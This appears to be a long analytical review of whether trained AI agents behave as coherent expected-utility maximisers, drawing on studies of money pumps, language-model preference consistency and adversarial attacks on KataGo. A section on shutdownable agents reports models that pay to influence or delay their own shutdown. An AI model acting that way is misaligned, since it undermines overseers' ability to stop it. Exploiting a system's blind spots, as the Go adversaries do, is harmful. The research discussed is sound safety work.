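A policy can reach the last limit. If it matches the best policy on dry and wet roads but scores 10 points less on ice, its average is only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 lower. If scores can only range from 0 to 1, a limit of 10 has no effect, because two scores can never differ by more than 1. The robot could then fail on every icy trip and lose only 0.001 from its average.

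The bound also gets looser as we divide worlds more finely. If there are ten equally common kinds of ice, each has a weight of 0.0001, and a dominating policy could gain up to 100 on any one of them, though not on all ten at once. A general-purpose agent may meet an enormous number of situations, nearly all with tiny weights.

For a world with zero weight there is no limit. Developers can leave a world out by accident. For example, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 random training trips is icy. The robot may still drive well on ice, because what it learned on wet roads may carry over, but having the highest average score on its training trips doesn't guarantee this.

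Conditions may change after training as well. If 10% of trips are icy once the robot is in use, a dominating policy could do better by 1 point on average, compared with 0.01 in training. A rival who could choose the road would choose ice every time, and the difference could be 10 points. The argument from competition is strongest when rivals are already present during training, or when developers retrain the system after each loss, because both make training give more weight to the situations the system handles badly.

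A dominated policy is not Bayes-optimal for any non-dogmatic prior, however small ε is. Describing a well-trained agent as an expected utility maximiser is therefore an approximation. It is good on average and in common situations, but it can be very bad in rare ones, including many that people worried about AI safety have in mind.

### Limits of the network

A policy is efficient only relative to the other policies available, and a network of fixed size can't compute every policy. In the earlier game of guessing a coin's bias, a network that can take in only one toss can base its guess on that toss and be right two thirds of the time with either coin. No other policy available to this network dominates that one. But a larger network that takes in three tosses and bases its guess on the majority is right 20/27 of the time, or about 74%, with either coin. The small network's policy, though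 efficient among its own options, is therefore inefficient among the larger network's.

However, gathering more information may lower the overall score. If we deduct 0.05 points for each toss, going by one toss scores about 0.67 − 0.05 = 0.62, and going by three scores about 0.74 − 0.15 = 0.59, so the simpler policy is now better. Wald already made deductions like this for observations, and we can do the same for thinking. A policy that looks inefficient when we consider only its results may then be efficient.

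This preserves the claim that the agent is efficient, but makes the claim less useful for prediction. An observer who doesn't know what resources the agent's computation uses can't tell whether an apparently poor choice is a mistake or a way of saving them. Levine points out that exact Bayesian updating takes a great deal of computation, and that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. An agent with ten available actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions. He describes an alternative model from neuroscience, in which the agent can represent only a limited family of beliefs and picks the one closest to the exact answer.

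A fixed network also can't implement every mixture of the policies it can compute. To choose between two policies at random, it needs a source of randomness, enough memory to keep following the one it chose, and room for both, which could take up to twice as many parameters. Without mixtures, a Pareto efficient policy may not maximise expected utility under any prior, as with the action that scored (2, 2) when the alternatives scored (1, 10) and (10, 1).

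Training that maximises an average would never lead to (2, 2), but developers who care more about the worst case might choose it. A training method that improves a policy by small steps may also get stuck there if every small change makes the policy worse. The trained agent would then be efficient among the policies its network can compute, but no weighting of the possible worlds would give its policy the highest average.

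### The agent's own preferences

According to coherence arguments, an agent that isn't coherent does worse by its own preferences. Training removes losses as measured by the developers' score, which may not match those preferences. Suppose the delivery robot's score counts parcels and ignores electricity. Between jobs, the robot drives from bay 1 to bay 2, then to bay 3, and back to bay 1. This habit doesn't reduce the number of parcels it delivers, so training doesn't tend to remove it. If the robot does care about its battery, which it might show by refusing to drain it in other ways, then its policy is efficient by the training score but dominated according to its own preferences.

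Levine counts reinforcement learning as a reason to expect trained agents to look like maximisers, since the reward is an explicit objective. But he warns that an agent often doesn't adopt the reward as its goal, especially in conditions unlike those of its training. If every parcel in training comes in a blue box, a robot that fetches parcels and a robot that fetches blue boxes will get the same score. Training can't favour one over the other, but they will behave differently if a parcel later comes in a red box.

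In *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), the forum user DragonGod argues more broadly against the idea that advanced systems will maximise a single fixed utility function. The post argues that evolution and deep learning instead produce systems that carry out whatever computations correlated with past success. Evolution selected mammals for leaving descendants, yet mammals value friendship and play for their own sake, and no fixed goal predicts their behaviour well. DragonGod calls all this low-confidence speculation.

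A commenter suggested a middle position, that agents may resolve the conflicts they notice between things they care about, so that one habit stops undoing the work of another, but won't necessarily turn themselves into global maximisers, because doing so would go against their current preferences. Other commenters replied that somebody could build a maximiser on purpose, for example by placing a capable system in a loop that evaluates plans and picks the best. DragonGod answered that people know how to build sophisticated systems only by searching for them, and that searches don't tend to find maximisers.

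The example of mammals is good evidence that selection for an objective needn't produce an agent with that objective, but it doesn't show that selection fails to produce efficient policies. A bundle of habits can have the highest possible average score in training, and its behaviour there is then Bayes-optimal for the training weights, however it works internally. But the score doesn't show how those habits will combine in a situation that training never covered.

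### Bales on whether AI will avoid exploitation

Bales considers whether pressure of this kind would make artificial general intelligence immune to exploitation, his term for being money-pumped. He accepts that developers will work hard to make such systems competent, that the most capable systems will tend to survive, and that AI will help to improve AI. All this will plausibly make the systems less exploitable. But he doubts they will become fully immune, because he thinks the drawbacks of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits.

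Immunity has no benefit if nobody tries to exploit you. To take advantage of an AI's inconsistent preferences, an adversary has to know about them, want to use them and be able to. If the preferences concern a rare mineral, for example, the adversary needs access to the mineral. Consistent preferences also don't protect you from most of what people ordinarily call exploitation, such as a fraudster lying to you or an investor profiting because they understand the stock market better than you do.

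Becoming Pareto efficient takes effort that could have gone into understanding the stock market. It also takes computation, and choosing as an expected utility maximiser would in every possible situation is intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. Bales doesn't treat this as decisive, since an agent can use coarser descriptions or approximate the ideal.

His third cost arises when an AI designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these, say the preference for C over A. If it prefers A to C instead, it will be willing to pay to get A rather than C, even though its designer prefers C.

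Bales also points to institutions that survive fierce competition without being coherent. Besides company boards, he mentions democracies, where one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Many animals seem to come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because more intelligent creatures have more complicated preferences, which are harder to keep consistent. He regards these considerations as suggestive but far from decisive.

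He suggests that a weaker claim might survive his objections, namely that there will be some pressure on these systems to approximate immunity to exploitation, especially in situations they are likely to meet, and even more so where exploitation is a serious risk. An agent could respond to that pressure and still lose out sometimes, so this claim is more cautious than the way people sometimes summarise his view, which is that AI will avoid exploitation where it is likely and costly.

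The ε bound supports the same pattern. It limits the weight of a world multiplied by the avoidable loss in it, so good training rules out losses that are both common and large but may leave losses that are rare or small. This applies only when being exploited lowers the training score.

Bales gives no figures for the benefits and drawbacks, and both could change. He mentions that an adversary might get hold of an AI's source code. Someone with a copy of the system could test millions of offers on it in private, which nobody can do to a person or a government. If that became common, immunity would be worth much more than his examples suggest.

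### Deriving properties from performance

A more modest approach is to assume only that an agent performs well, and to work out what else must be true of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states, all of which it can observe and reach. It receives goals with up to n stages, such as reaching one state and then another. They assume that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They make no assumptions about its preferences and don't require it to satisfy any axioms.

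They prove that we can then infer how the agent's environment works from its choices. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes. We ask a robot to push it ten times and pursue one of two goals: that the door opens at most k times, or that it opens more than k times. The robot must signal its choice with its first action. An optimal robot will choose "more than k" when k is 0, 1 or 2, and "at most k" when k is 3 or higher. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives us the 30%.

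In general, if an action leads to some result with probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a result happens half the time and an agent achieves only half the best possible success rate. The agent's choices reveal the result's probability to within 0.14 if it can handle goals with 51 stages, and to within 0.014 if it can handle 5,001. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have learned a great deal about its environment, even if it often fails.

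This result also doesn't ensure accuracy about rare events. If P is 0.001, the error may be 0.0014, larger than P itself, even for an optimal agent that can handle 1,001 stages. An agent that pursues only immediate results needn't have learned any of these probabilities.

A real agent is unlikely to meet the condition for every goal. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers' method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

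They contrast their theorem with Savage's. One can fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts completely at random, but the fitted beliefs don't show that the agent has learned anything. Their theorem concerns knowledge of the real environment. It shows that anyone who had the agent's policy could extract this knowledge, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

Levine describes an earlier theorem by Richens and his colleague Tom Everitt, in which the task stays the same and the environment changes. In Levine's example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. An experimenter makes the condition present with probability α and tells the agent α. As α rises, a competent agent switches treatments at the point where they are equally good, and this point reveals what it has learned about their effects. An agent that copes well with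 enough changes like this reveals an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score.

Levine notes that many combinations of a goal and a model fit the same behaviour, so the experimenter has to know what the agent is trying to achieve. All these theorems take the goal as given. They would apply to an agent that pursues whatever goal people assign it and has no preferences of its own between goals, so they don't support the prediction that a capable agent will have a utility function.

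Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and can't observe everything. For an agent that randomises, the result requires the shortfall δ to be below one half. This is because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" will pick the better goal half the time, so it gets at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the door's chances of opening.

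*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of tests, which is closer to what training provides. Each test is a bet on whether an event will happen. If the event is 75% likely, an agent that picks the less likely side with probability q succeeds 0.75 − 0.5q of the time, which falls short of the best possible rate by a fraction 0.5q / 0.75. An agent that falls short by 1% on bets like this picks the less likely side 1.5% of the time. But if the event is only 51% likely, an agent with the same shortfall picks the less likely side about a quarter of the time.

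Nayebi also shows what an agent has to remember. Suppose its memory treats two histories as the same although they call for opposite bets. It will then do badly after at least one of them. If a group of tests makes up a share p of the total, the chance that a random test from the group, with a random pair of histories, exposes a confusion of this kind is at most

2 × (average shortfall) / (p × c)

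where c depends on how one-sided the bets are, and is two thirds when the likelier side has at least a 75% chance. With an average shortfall of 0.01, the limit is 6% for a group that makes up half the tests. For a group that makes up a thousandth of them, the formula gives 30, and since no probability can be more than one, the agent may confuse every such pair of histories in that group. As in the ε bound, dividing by a small weight leaves rare situations unconstrained.

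## How consistent are the preferences of trained AI systems?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 large language models. They report that the more capable a model is, the better a single utility function describes its choices, and the closer it comes to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. They call the models' value systems emergent because they think the models acquired them in training without anyone intending it. If they are right, ordinary training already moves systems in the direction the coherence argument predicts.

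### Fitting a utility function to a language model

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed the model two at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick the first or the second. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they used an algorithm to select the ones likely to be most informative.

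A model may give different answers to the same question, so the researchers didn't look for a fixed utility for each outcome. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is one half, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of the choices and checked how well they predicted the rest. Their predictions were more accurate for larger models.

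They tested three of the properties that expected utility maximisation requires:

- For completeness, they measured how decisively a model chose between two outcomes across repetitions and orderings. Larger models were more decisive.
- For transitivity, they sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated the chance of a cycle. It fell below 1% in the largest models, whereas a model that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time.
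- For expected utility, they had models choose between lotteries as well as definite outcomes. They then compared the utility fitted to each lottery with the probability-weighted average for its prizes. The average difference shrank as models improved on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects.

Some of the lotteries didn't state any odds, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. The value a model gives to that outcome should be about the average of the values it gives to each possible Democratic winner, weighted by their chances. More capable models also came closer to this average, with a correlation of about −0.68 between exam score and error.

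These results are far from chance, but consistency on average isn't enough for the coherence argument. Five hundred outcomes make about 20.7 million sets of three, so a model with cycles in 1% of them would have about 207,000 cycles. Many of these may be noise between outcomes that the model values almost equally. Still, someone trying to exploit the model would search for cycles rather than pick outcomes at random.

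A small average error on lotteries is also compatible with the Allais preferences. Suppose $5 million has a utility of 1, $1 million has 0.88, and nothing has 0. An expected utility maximiser would take a 90% chance of $5 million over a sure $1 million, since 0.9 is more than 0.88. A model that undervalued this one gamble by 0.03 would take the sure million. If it valued the other gambles correctly, it would still prefer a 45% chance of $5 million, worth 0.45, to a 50% chance of $1 million, worth 0.44, and so would violate independence.

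Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models act on the fitted utilities when they answer freely, for example when asked which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. So in many cases they either chose something worse by their own standards or weren't guided by the fitted utilities. *Do LLMs have desires* gives some support to the second explanation. In its experiment, models didn't perform better on a task when offered an outcome with high fitted utility as an incentive, although they easily did when told to make an effort or to play a role.

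The models in *Utility Engineering*, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The trend with capability may have continued, but the figures don't describe current systems.

### Why a forced choice can't reveal a preferential gap

Mazeika and colleagues mention that an agent may have a preferential gap between two outcomes, but their prompt requires a model to answer "A" or "B", so it can't express one. A model that is indifferent and a model that can't compare the outcomes might both pick at random, or always pick the same letter. Greater decisiveness shows that there are fewer close calls, but not whether the remaining ones are cases of indifference or preferential gaps.

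When GPT-4o had no clear favourite between two options, it tended to answer "A" whichever order they came in, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, because utility functions fit a model's choices much better if such answers count as a 50–50 split. But a preferential gap would also produce a 50–50 split, so the better fit doesn't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

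A good fit doesn't rule out gaps either, because the fitted variances can account for the choices that gaps produce. Suppose a model always prefers A+ to A but picks at random between B and either of them, which is the pattern the sweetening test uses to detect a gap. If A, A+ and B have average utilities of 0, 1 and 0.5, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.3 and 5, the formula predicts that the model will choose A+ over A 99% of the time, A+ over B 54% of the time, and B over A 54% of the time. These predictions are close to the model's actual choices, even though no ordinary utility function represents its preferences. To find gaps, researchers would have to run the sweetening test itself.

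Another approach is to let the model decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 language models two extra answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When asked directly about preferences, the models chose one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The results depended heavily on the model and the type of question. In tests that inferred preferences from concrete scenarios, versions of Mistral-3-8B almost always gave a neutral answer, while Llama models mostly chose one of the options. "Depends" sounds more like a gap in the model's preferences than "Equal Preference", but a model might also answer "Depends" because the question leaves out information it needs.

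The answer format can change what researchers conclude about a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from forced choices that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared two rating scales for similar questions. On a four-point scale that forced the model to favour some lives over others, its scores produced a ranking of countries, much as in the earlier work. The scores were much more uniform on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

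Mazeika and colleagues had run their own robustness checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, changed the labels and placed them in long software logs. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, but every version forced a choice. A correlation across hundreds of outcomes also depends mostly on large differences in utility, such as the one between an asteroid strike and a kayak. It would hardly change if preferences between outcomes of similar utility shifted.

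### Portfolios, cycles and bets

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave 12 more recent models a narrower test. They asked the models to choose between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The researchers could read the probability of each letter directly for the seven models with published weights, and mostly estimated it for the other five by asking repeatedly.

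The scores below run from 0 to 1. In the first column, both options are the same portfolio, and a model scores 1 if it picks each letter half the time. In the second, one portfolio has a higher return and a lower risk. In the third, two choices imply a ranking of three portfolios, and the score is the share of cases in which the third choice agrees with that ranking. A model that chose at random would score about 0.5 on this test. In the last column, the researchers add a third portfolio that is worse than both others and check whether this changes the odds between the original two.

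| Model | Identical options | Dominance | Transitivity | Irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.920 |

All 12 models got a perfect score for dominance, and four also did for transitivity. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, with a cycle in one in seven cases. A quadratic utility function that penalises risk described the open models' choices well, and every model was risk-averse. The researchers could also change a model's attitude to risk by training it further on choices that fitted a different target.

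The last column shows how much irrelevant options matter. If adding the third portfolio multiplies the odds between the other two by r, the score is 2/(1 + r). Gemma's score of 0.122 therefore means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, enough to turn an even split into 94% against 6%. Buchanan and Foster point out that such a change usually alters the strength of a model's preference without reversing it, so it affects the choice only when the two portfolios are close.

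This principle, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, differs from the independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries. The experiment has no mixtures, so it can't detect the Allais preferences. It measures completeness as the probability that the model answers with one of the offered letters, so it doesn't test for preferential gaps either.

Buchanan and Foster warn that a counterparty could use cyclic preferences to extract wealth from whoever delegates decisions to a model, but they didn't run a money pump. Each question came in a separate session, so a model couldn't remember what it had already turned down. In a real series of trades, it may or may not remember and refuse the last swap.

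Position bias could also be exploitable. The researchers averaged over both orders before they scored dominance and transitivity, but someone who writes the offers can choose the order. If a model likes the first option enough to accept something a cent worse, a trader could list the worse option first every time and take a cent with each swap. Buchanan and Foster say that the bias costs nothing, because it determines the choice only when the portfolios are identical. But their portfolios differ in whole percentage points of return and in steps of five points of standard deviation, so they didn't offer the models anything worse by just a cent.

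Xu and colleagues also found cycles when they asked language models to judge pairs of answers. These cycles made the final ranking depend on which answer they used as the baseline. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which cites this work, reports that several hidden rankings predict a model's choices better than one does. This could explain cycles. If a model used the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, although none of the rankings contains a cycle.

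*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) tests for Dutch books instead of money pumps. It measured how confident four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, were in sets of logically related statements, such as a statement and its negation. It then calculated the most that a bookmaker could be sure of winning from the models. The researchers had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median amount was below 0.05. When the question format stayed the same, the inconsistency was negligible by this standard. But the models' confidence depended on context. If a model is 50% confident of a statement in one format and 60% confident in another, a bookmaker can buy a dollar bet on it from the model for 50 cents and sell it back for 60.

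Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, test beliefs and choices together. They ask a model for its probabilities and for the decision it would make, then find the weights on avoiding different mistakes that best explain its decisions. This is closer to what expected utility theory requires, since a model could have consistent beliefs and a consistent ranking of outcomes but fail to use its beliefs when it acts on that ranking.

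### Do errors become more systematic?

All these tests ask for short answers. Agents that work on long tasks have many more chances to be inconsistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models that fail at such tasks fail in a consistent way. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's typical answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias, while one that picks a different wrong option each time has high variance. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error.

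The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, real software bugs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But when they compared attempts at the same question, the longer attempts were also more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

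As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though theaforementioned trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget, or combining several answers, reduced incoherence.

Error-incoherence can rise even as behaviour becomes less erratic. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.1, while a large model has 0.05 for each. Error-incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, but the large model's total error is a quarter of the small model's, and its variance is half.

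Scattered error also doesn't show that an agent isn't an expected utility maximiser, since an agent that considers four answers equally likely may as well guess at random. Hägele and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking the frontier models for probabilities, so that a model can report its uncertainty every time instead of guessing. In other cases the variation causes avoidable errors. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and its errors are independent, the majority of three attempts is correct 64.8% of the time. Whether this makes the single attempt a dominated policy depends on the resources two more attempts would use.

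Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this for errors on long tasks, in 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced. The results don't contradict *Utility Engineering*, because Hägele and colleagues measure bias against a target set by the researchers, not whether the model's choices satisfy the axioms. A model could have a stable ranking of outcomes and still be erratic when trying to bring about the ones it prefers.

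### Training agents to have preferential gaps

Thornley's proposal for agents that don't resist shutdown depends on incomplete preferences. The agent should have preferences only between courses of action that end in shutdown at the same time. It would choose at random between courses that end at different times, and then do as well as it could within the one it chose.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) designed a reward to produce this behaviour. Their agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to delay shutdown. The reward depended on the share an agent collected of the coins available in a run of that length, so a long run wasn't worth more just because it had more coins. Each agent repeated the same grid many times, and each time it chose a length, the reward for choosing that length again was multiplied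 by a number below one. If that number is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run three times and the short run once, collecting the same share of coins earns 0.81 times as much in a fourth long run as in a second short one. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs and to collect coins effectively in each.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied the method to neural networks and language models. According to an October 2026 update to a summary of this work, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, the order of the options had caused some of the language model results. A model that always picks the first option seems to choose at random if researchers shuffle the options. The team therefore repeated the experiments on four larger models that reasoned before they answered, and checked that most of the randomness remained when the order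 was fixed.

In a typical question, a model could finish a legal summary that scored 3 and shut down early, or one that scored 6 and shut down later. It could also deliver a worse summary at either time. Entropy measures how randomly a model chooses between the shutdown times. It is 0 if the model always picks the same time and 1 if it picks each equally often. Models trained with an ordinary reward had an entropy of at most 0.06. Those trained with the new reward had an entropy between 0.65 and 0.88, and they almost always delivered the better summary for the time they had chosen. They randomised even though the summary scores varied from question to question. This looks more like a preferential gap than indifference, since an indifferent agent would come to prefer an option whose score was raised.

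The team then tested the models on choices unlike those in training. In one, a legal summary will score 3 if the model shuts down early, which has a 65% chance, and 9 if it shuts down late. The model can raise the chance of a late shutdown from 35% to 75%, but the effort lowers both scores by two points. The expected score would still rise from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximised it would make the effort. A model with the intended gaps wouldn't, because it would score lower whether it shut down early or late.

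| Model | Pays to influence shutdown, ordinary reward | Pays to influence shutdown, new reward | Takes a dominating option, ordinary reward | Takes a dominating option, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 99.4% | 94.6% |

The new reward made models less willing to give something up for a later shutdown, but all four still did so in most cases. The effect was larger on a second set of questions, where the expected score rose by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. On those questions, the share of cases in which models made this trade fell by 17 to 27 percentage points, and two of the models made it less than half the time.

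The last two columns cover cases where influencing shutdown raised the score at one or both times and lowered it at neither. Refusing to influence it is then a dominated choice, even for an agent with the intended gaps. The new reward made this mistake more common in every model, though the rate stayed below 6%. Training the models to randomise probably caused the increase by making them slightly more random elsewhere, since the gaps themselves give an agent no reason to refuse.

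These experiments show that developers can train systems to behave as if they had incomplete preferences without making them much worse at their tasks. They don't test Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down, because each question involves only one choice. Without that policy, an agent that chose at random at both steps of Chang's money pump would end up with A− a quarter of the time.

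### Go programs that lose to weak play

Some of the best evidence of dominated behaviour in a highly capable system comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program first published in 2019, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained specifically to beat it, which won by exploiting its blind spots, without playing strong Go. The best-known attack leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it fails to protect in time. Professional players had used KataGo for years, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

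The case avoids many difficulties of testing language models. Training rewards KataGo for winning, so there is little doubt about what counts as a loss. A policy that defended the rings properly but otherwise played like KataGo would win more often against these opponents and do no worse against anyone else. If KataGo's network could represent such a policy, its current policy is dominated.

KataGo's developers tried to correct the weakness by starting some of its practice games from positions based on the attack. They began with 0.08% of games in December 2022 and later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) then trained a new adversary, which won 56% of its games against the version from May 2024. KataGo ran 65,536 steps of search per move in these games, so it didn't lose for lack of computation. A human expert could also reproduce the attacks.

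This may be partly because few training games start from ring positions. Suppose 0.3% of them do. A network could win 33 percentage points fewer of those games than the best possible network, and its overall win rate would be only 0.1 percentage points lower. An ordinary opponent rarely creates a ring position, but the adversary tries to create one in every game.

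## What would expected utility maximisation tell us about an agent's behaviour?

KataGo's defeats count as mistakes because its developers trained it to win. Someone who knew nothing about its training could claim that it wanted to lose those games exactly as it did, and its moves alone wouldn't prove them wrong. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah made a general objection of this kind to coherence arguments, pointing out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Learning that an agent maximises expected utility therefore doesn't, by itself, tell us what it will do.

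### A utility function for twitching

Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. Suppose its policy prescribes a movement after every history, where a history is everything the robot has observed and done so far. We can assign a complete history a utility of 1 if the robot made the prescribed movement at every step, and 0 otherwise. The robot then gets a utility of 1 whatever happens around it, while any policy that might depart from the prescribed movements has an expected utility below 1. So the robot is an expected utility maximiser. The same construction works for any other such policy. If a random number generator drives the twitching, the robot still maximises expected utility under a function that gives every history the same utility.

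Shah's own version awards a point for each prescribed movement, but a reader pointed out that this can fail to match the robot's behaviour if the robot might stop working. Suppose its battery lasts for 10 movements, but by skipping one to plug itself in, it could make 99 more. A robot maximising points would plug itself in, which this robot never does. The all-or-nothing function avoids the problem because the robot gets the full utility of 1 by making the prescribed movements until its battery runs out.

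Another reader worried that a twitching robot could be dangerous because it might seize resources to keep twitching. Shah agreed that an agent trying to maximise its future twitching could be a threat, but this robot isn't trying to do that. If it breaks down, the utility function that fits its behaviour is one that assigns the highest utility to breaking down at that moment. Such a function describes what the robot does but gives no reason to expect it to protect itself.

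Shah also imagines a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything exactly. If advanced AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But the axioms about lotteries would not constrain the AI's behaviour in that world. The AI would only have to rank outcomes consistently, and nobody could infer from a consistent ranking that an AI will take over.

He sees the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. With 1,000 outcomes there are 499,500 pairs to choose between and infinitely many lotteries, yet 1,000 utilities are enough to predict every choice. The theorem doesn't restrict what those utilities are.

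Shah thinks people will probably build advanced AI agents with goals, and that the evidence for this comes from facts about developers and training methods. If an agent explicitly represents a utility function and maximises it, he would usually expect goal-directed behaviour, because a function that someone can write down is probably simple.

### Histories, final states and resources

The twitching robot counts as a maximiser only because its utility function can depend on every detail of its history. Suppose instead that it has two positions, left and right, and that at each step it moves to the other one, though it could stay still.

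| What the utility depends on | When constant twitching is optimal |
|---|---|
| The whole history | Always, for a suitable function |
| The final position | Only if both positions are equally good |
| The charge left in the battery, with more always better | Never, if moving uses more charge than staying still |

The second row follows from what the robot does with one step remaining. It moves right if it is on the left and left if it is on the right, so each side must be at least as good as the other.

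This is a small case of Wentworth and Lorell's toy coherence theorem, which assumes no uncertainty. The theorem rules out some behaviour because it assumes the agent cares only about its final state, and anyone applying it to a real system has to show that this assumption holds.

The restriction doesn't fit everything people value. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They may have wanted to visit Paris, but if only the final state matters, the airline has money-pumped them.

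Money pumps work in the same way. The coffee drinker who pays a cent to get back her own cup has wasted the cent if she cares only about coffee and money. But she might see cup A at the start and cup A after two swaps as different outcomes. Philosophers call distinguishing outcomes in this way fine individuation. If there is no limit on it, no series of choices can prove that someone's preferences are cyclic. One proposed remedy is to ask her whether she drew the distinction, which relies on evidence other than her choices.

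One critic of Shah thought he had missed the point, because training would remove such strange preferences. Reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes penalises strategies that go in circles, so it is unlikely to produce an agent that values going in circles for its own sake. Another commenter replied that this supplies a premise Shah had said was missing. The argument has to establish that an agent cares about outcomes before it can be used to predict what a capable agent of that kind will do. This may be established by facts about training, but not by a theorem about consistent preferences. Even then, training discourages going in circles only when doing so lowers the score the developers assign.

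Another reply to Shah is that real agents have limited computation. A policy that responded arbitrarily to every history would need an impossibly large lookup table, since even 100 yes-or-no observations can occur in about 10³⁰ different sequences. Real agents must therefore behave more regularly. But regular behaviour can still be aimless, as with a random number generator wired to a motor, which needs hardly any computation.

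### Pressure towards goals

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but she argues that coherence arguments can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. She also points out that finding a utility function to fit what an agent did doesn't show that the agent is coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the mornings it had paid extra for. An observer could fit a utility function to this behaviour by saying the program likes agreeing to things. But suppose it really wants its owner to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently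 from one comparison to the next. Then it is giving away money for nothing, which it doesn't want to do, so it has a reason to change its preferences.

This relies on a difference between preferences and behaviour, which Grace illustrates with two parked cars. In the first, a couple are enjoying sitting together. In the second, one person wants to climb a mountain, their partner wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument. In the same way, a robot that twitches because of conflicting urges may start to behave differently if it can notice and resolve the conflict.

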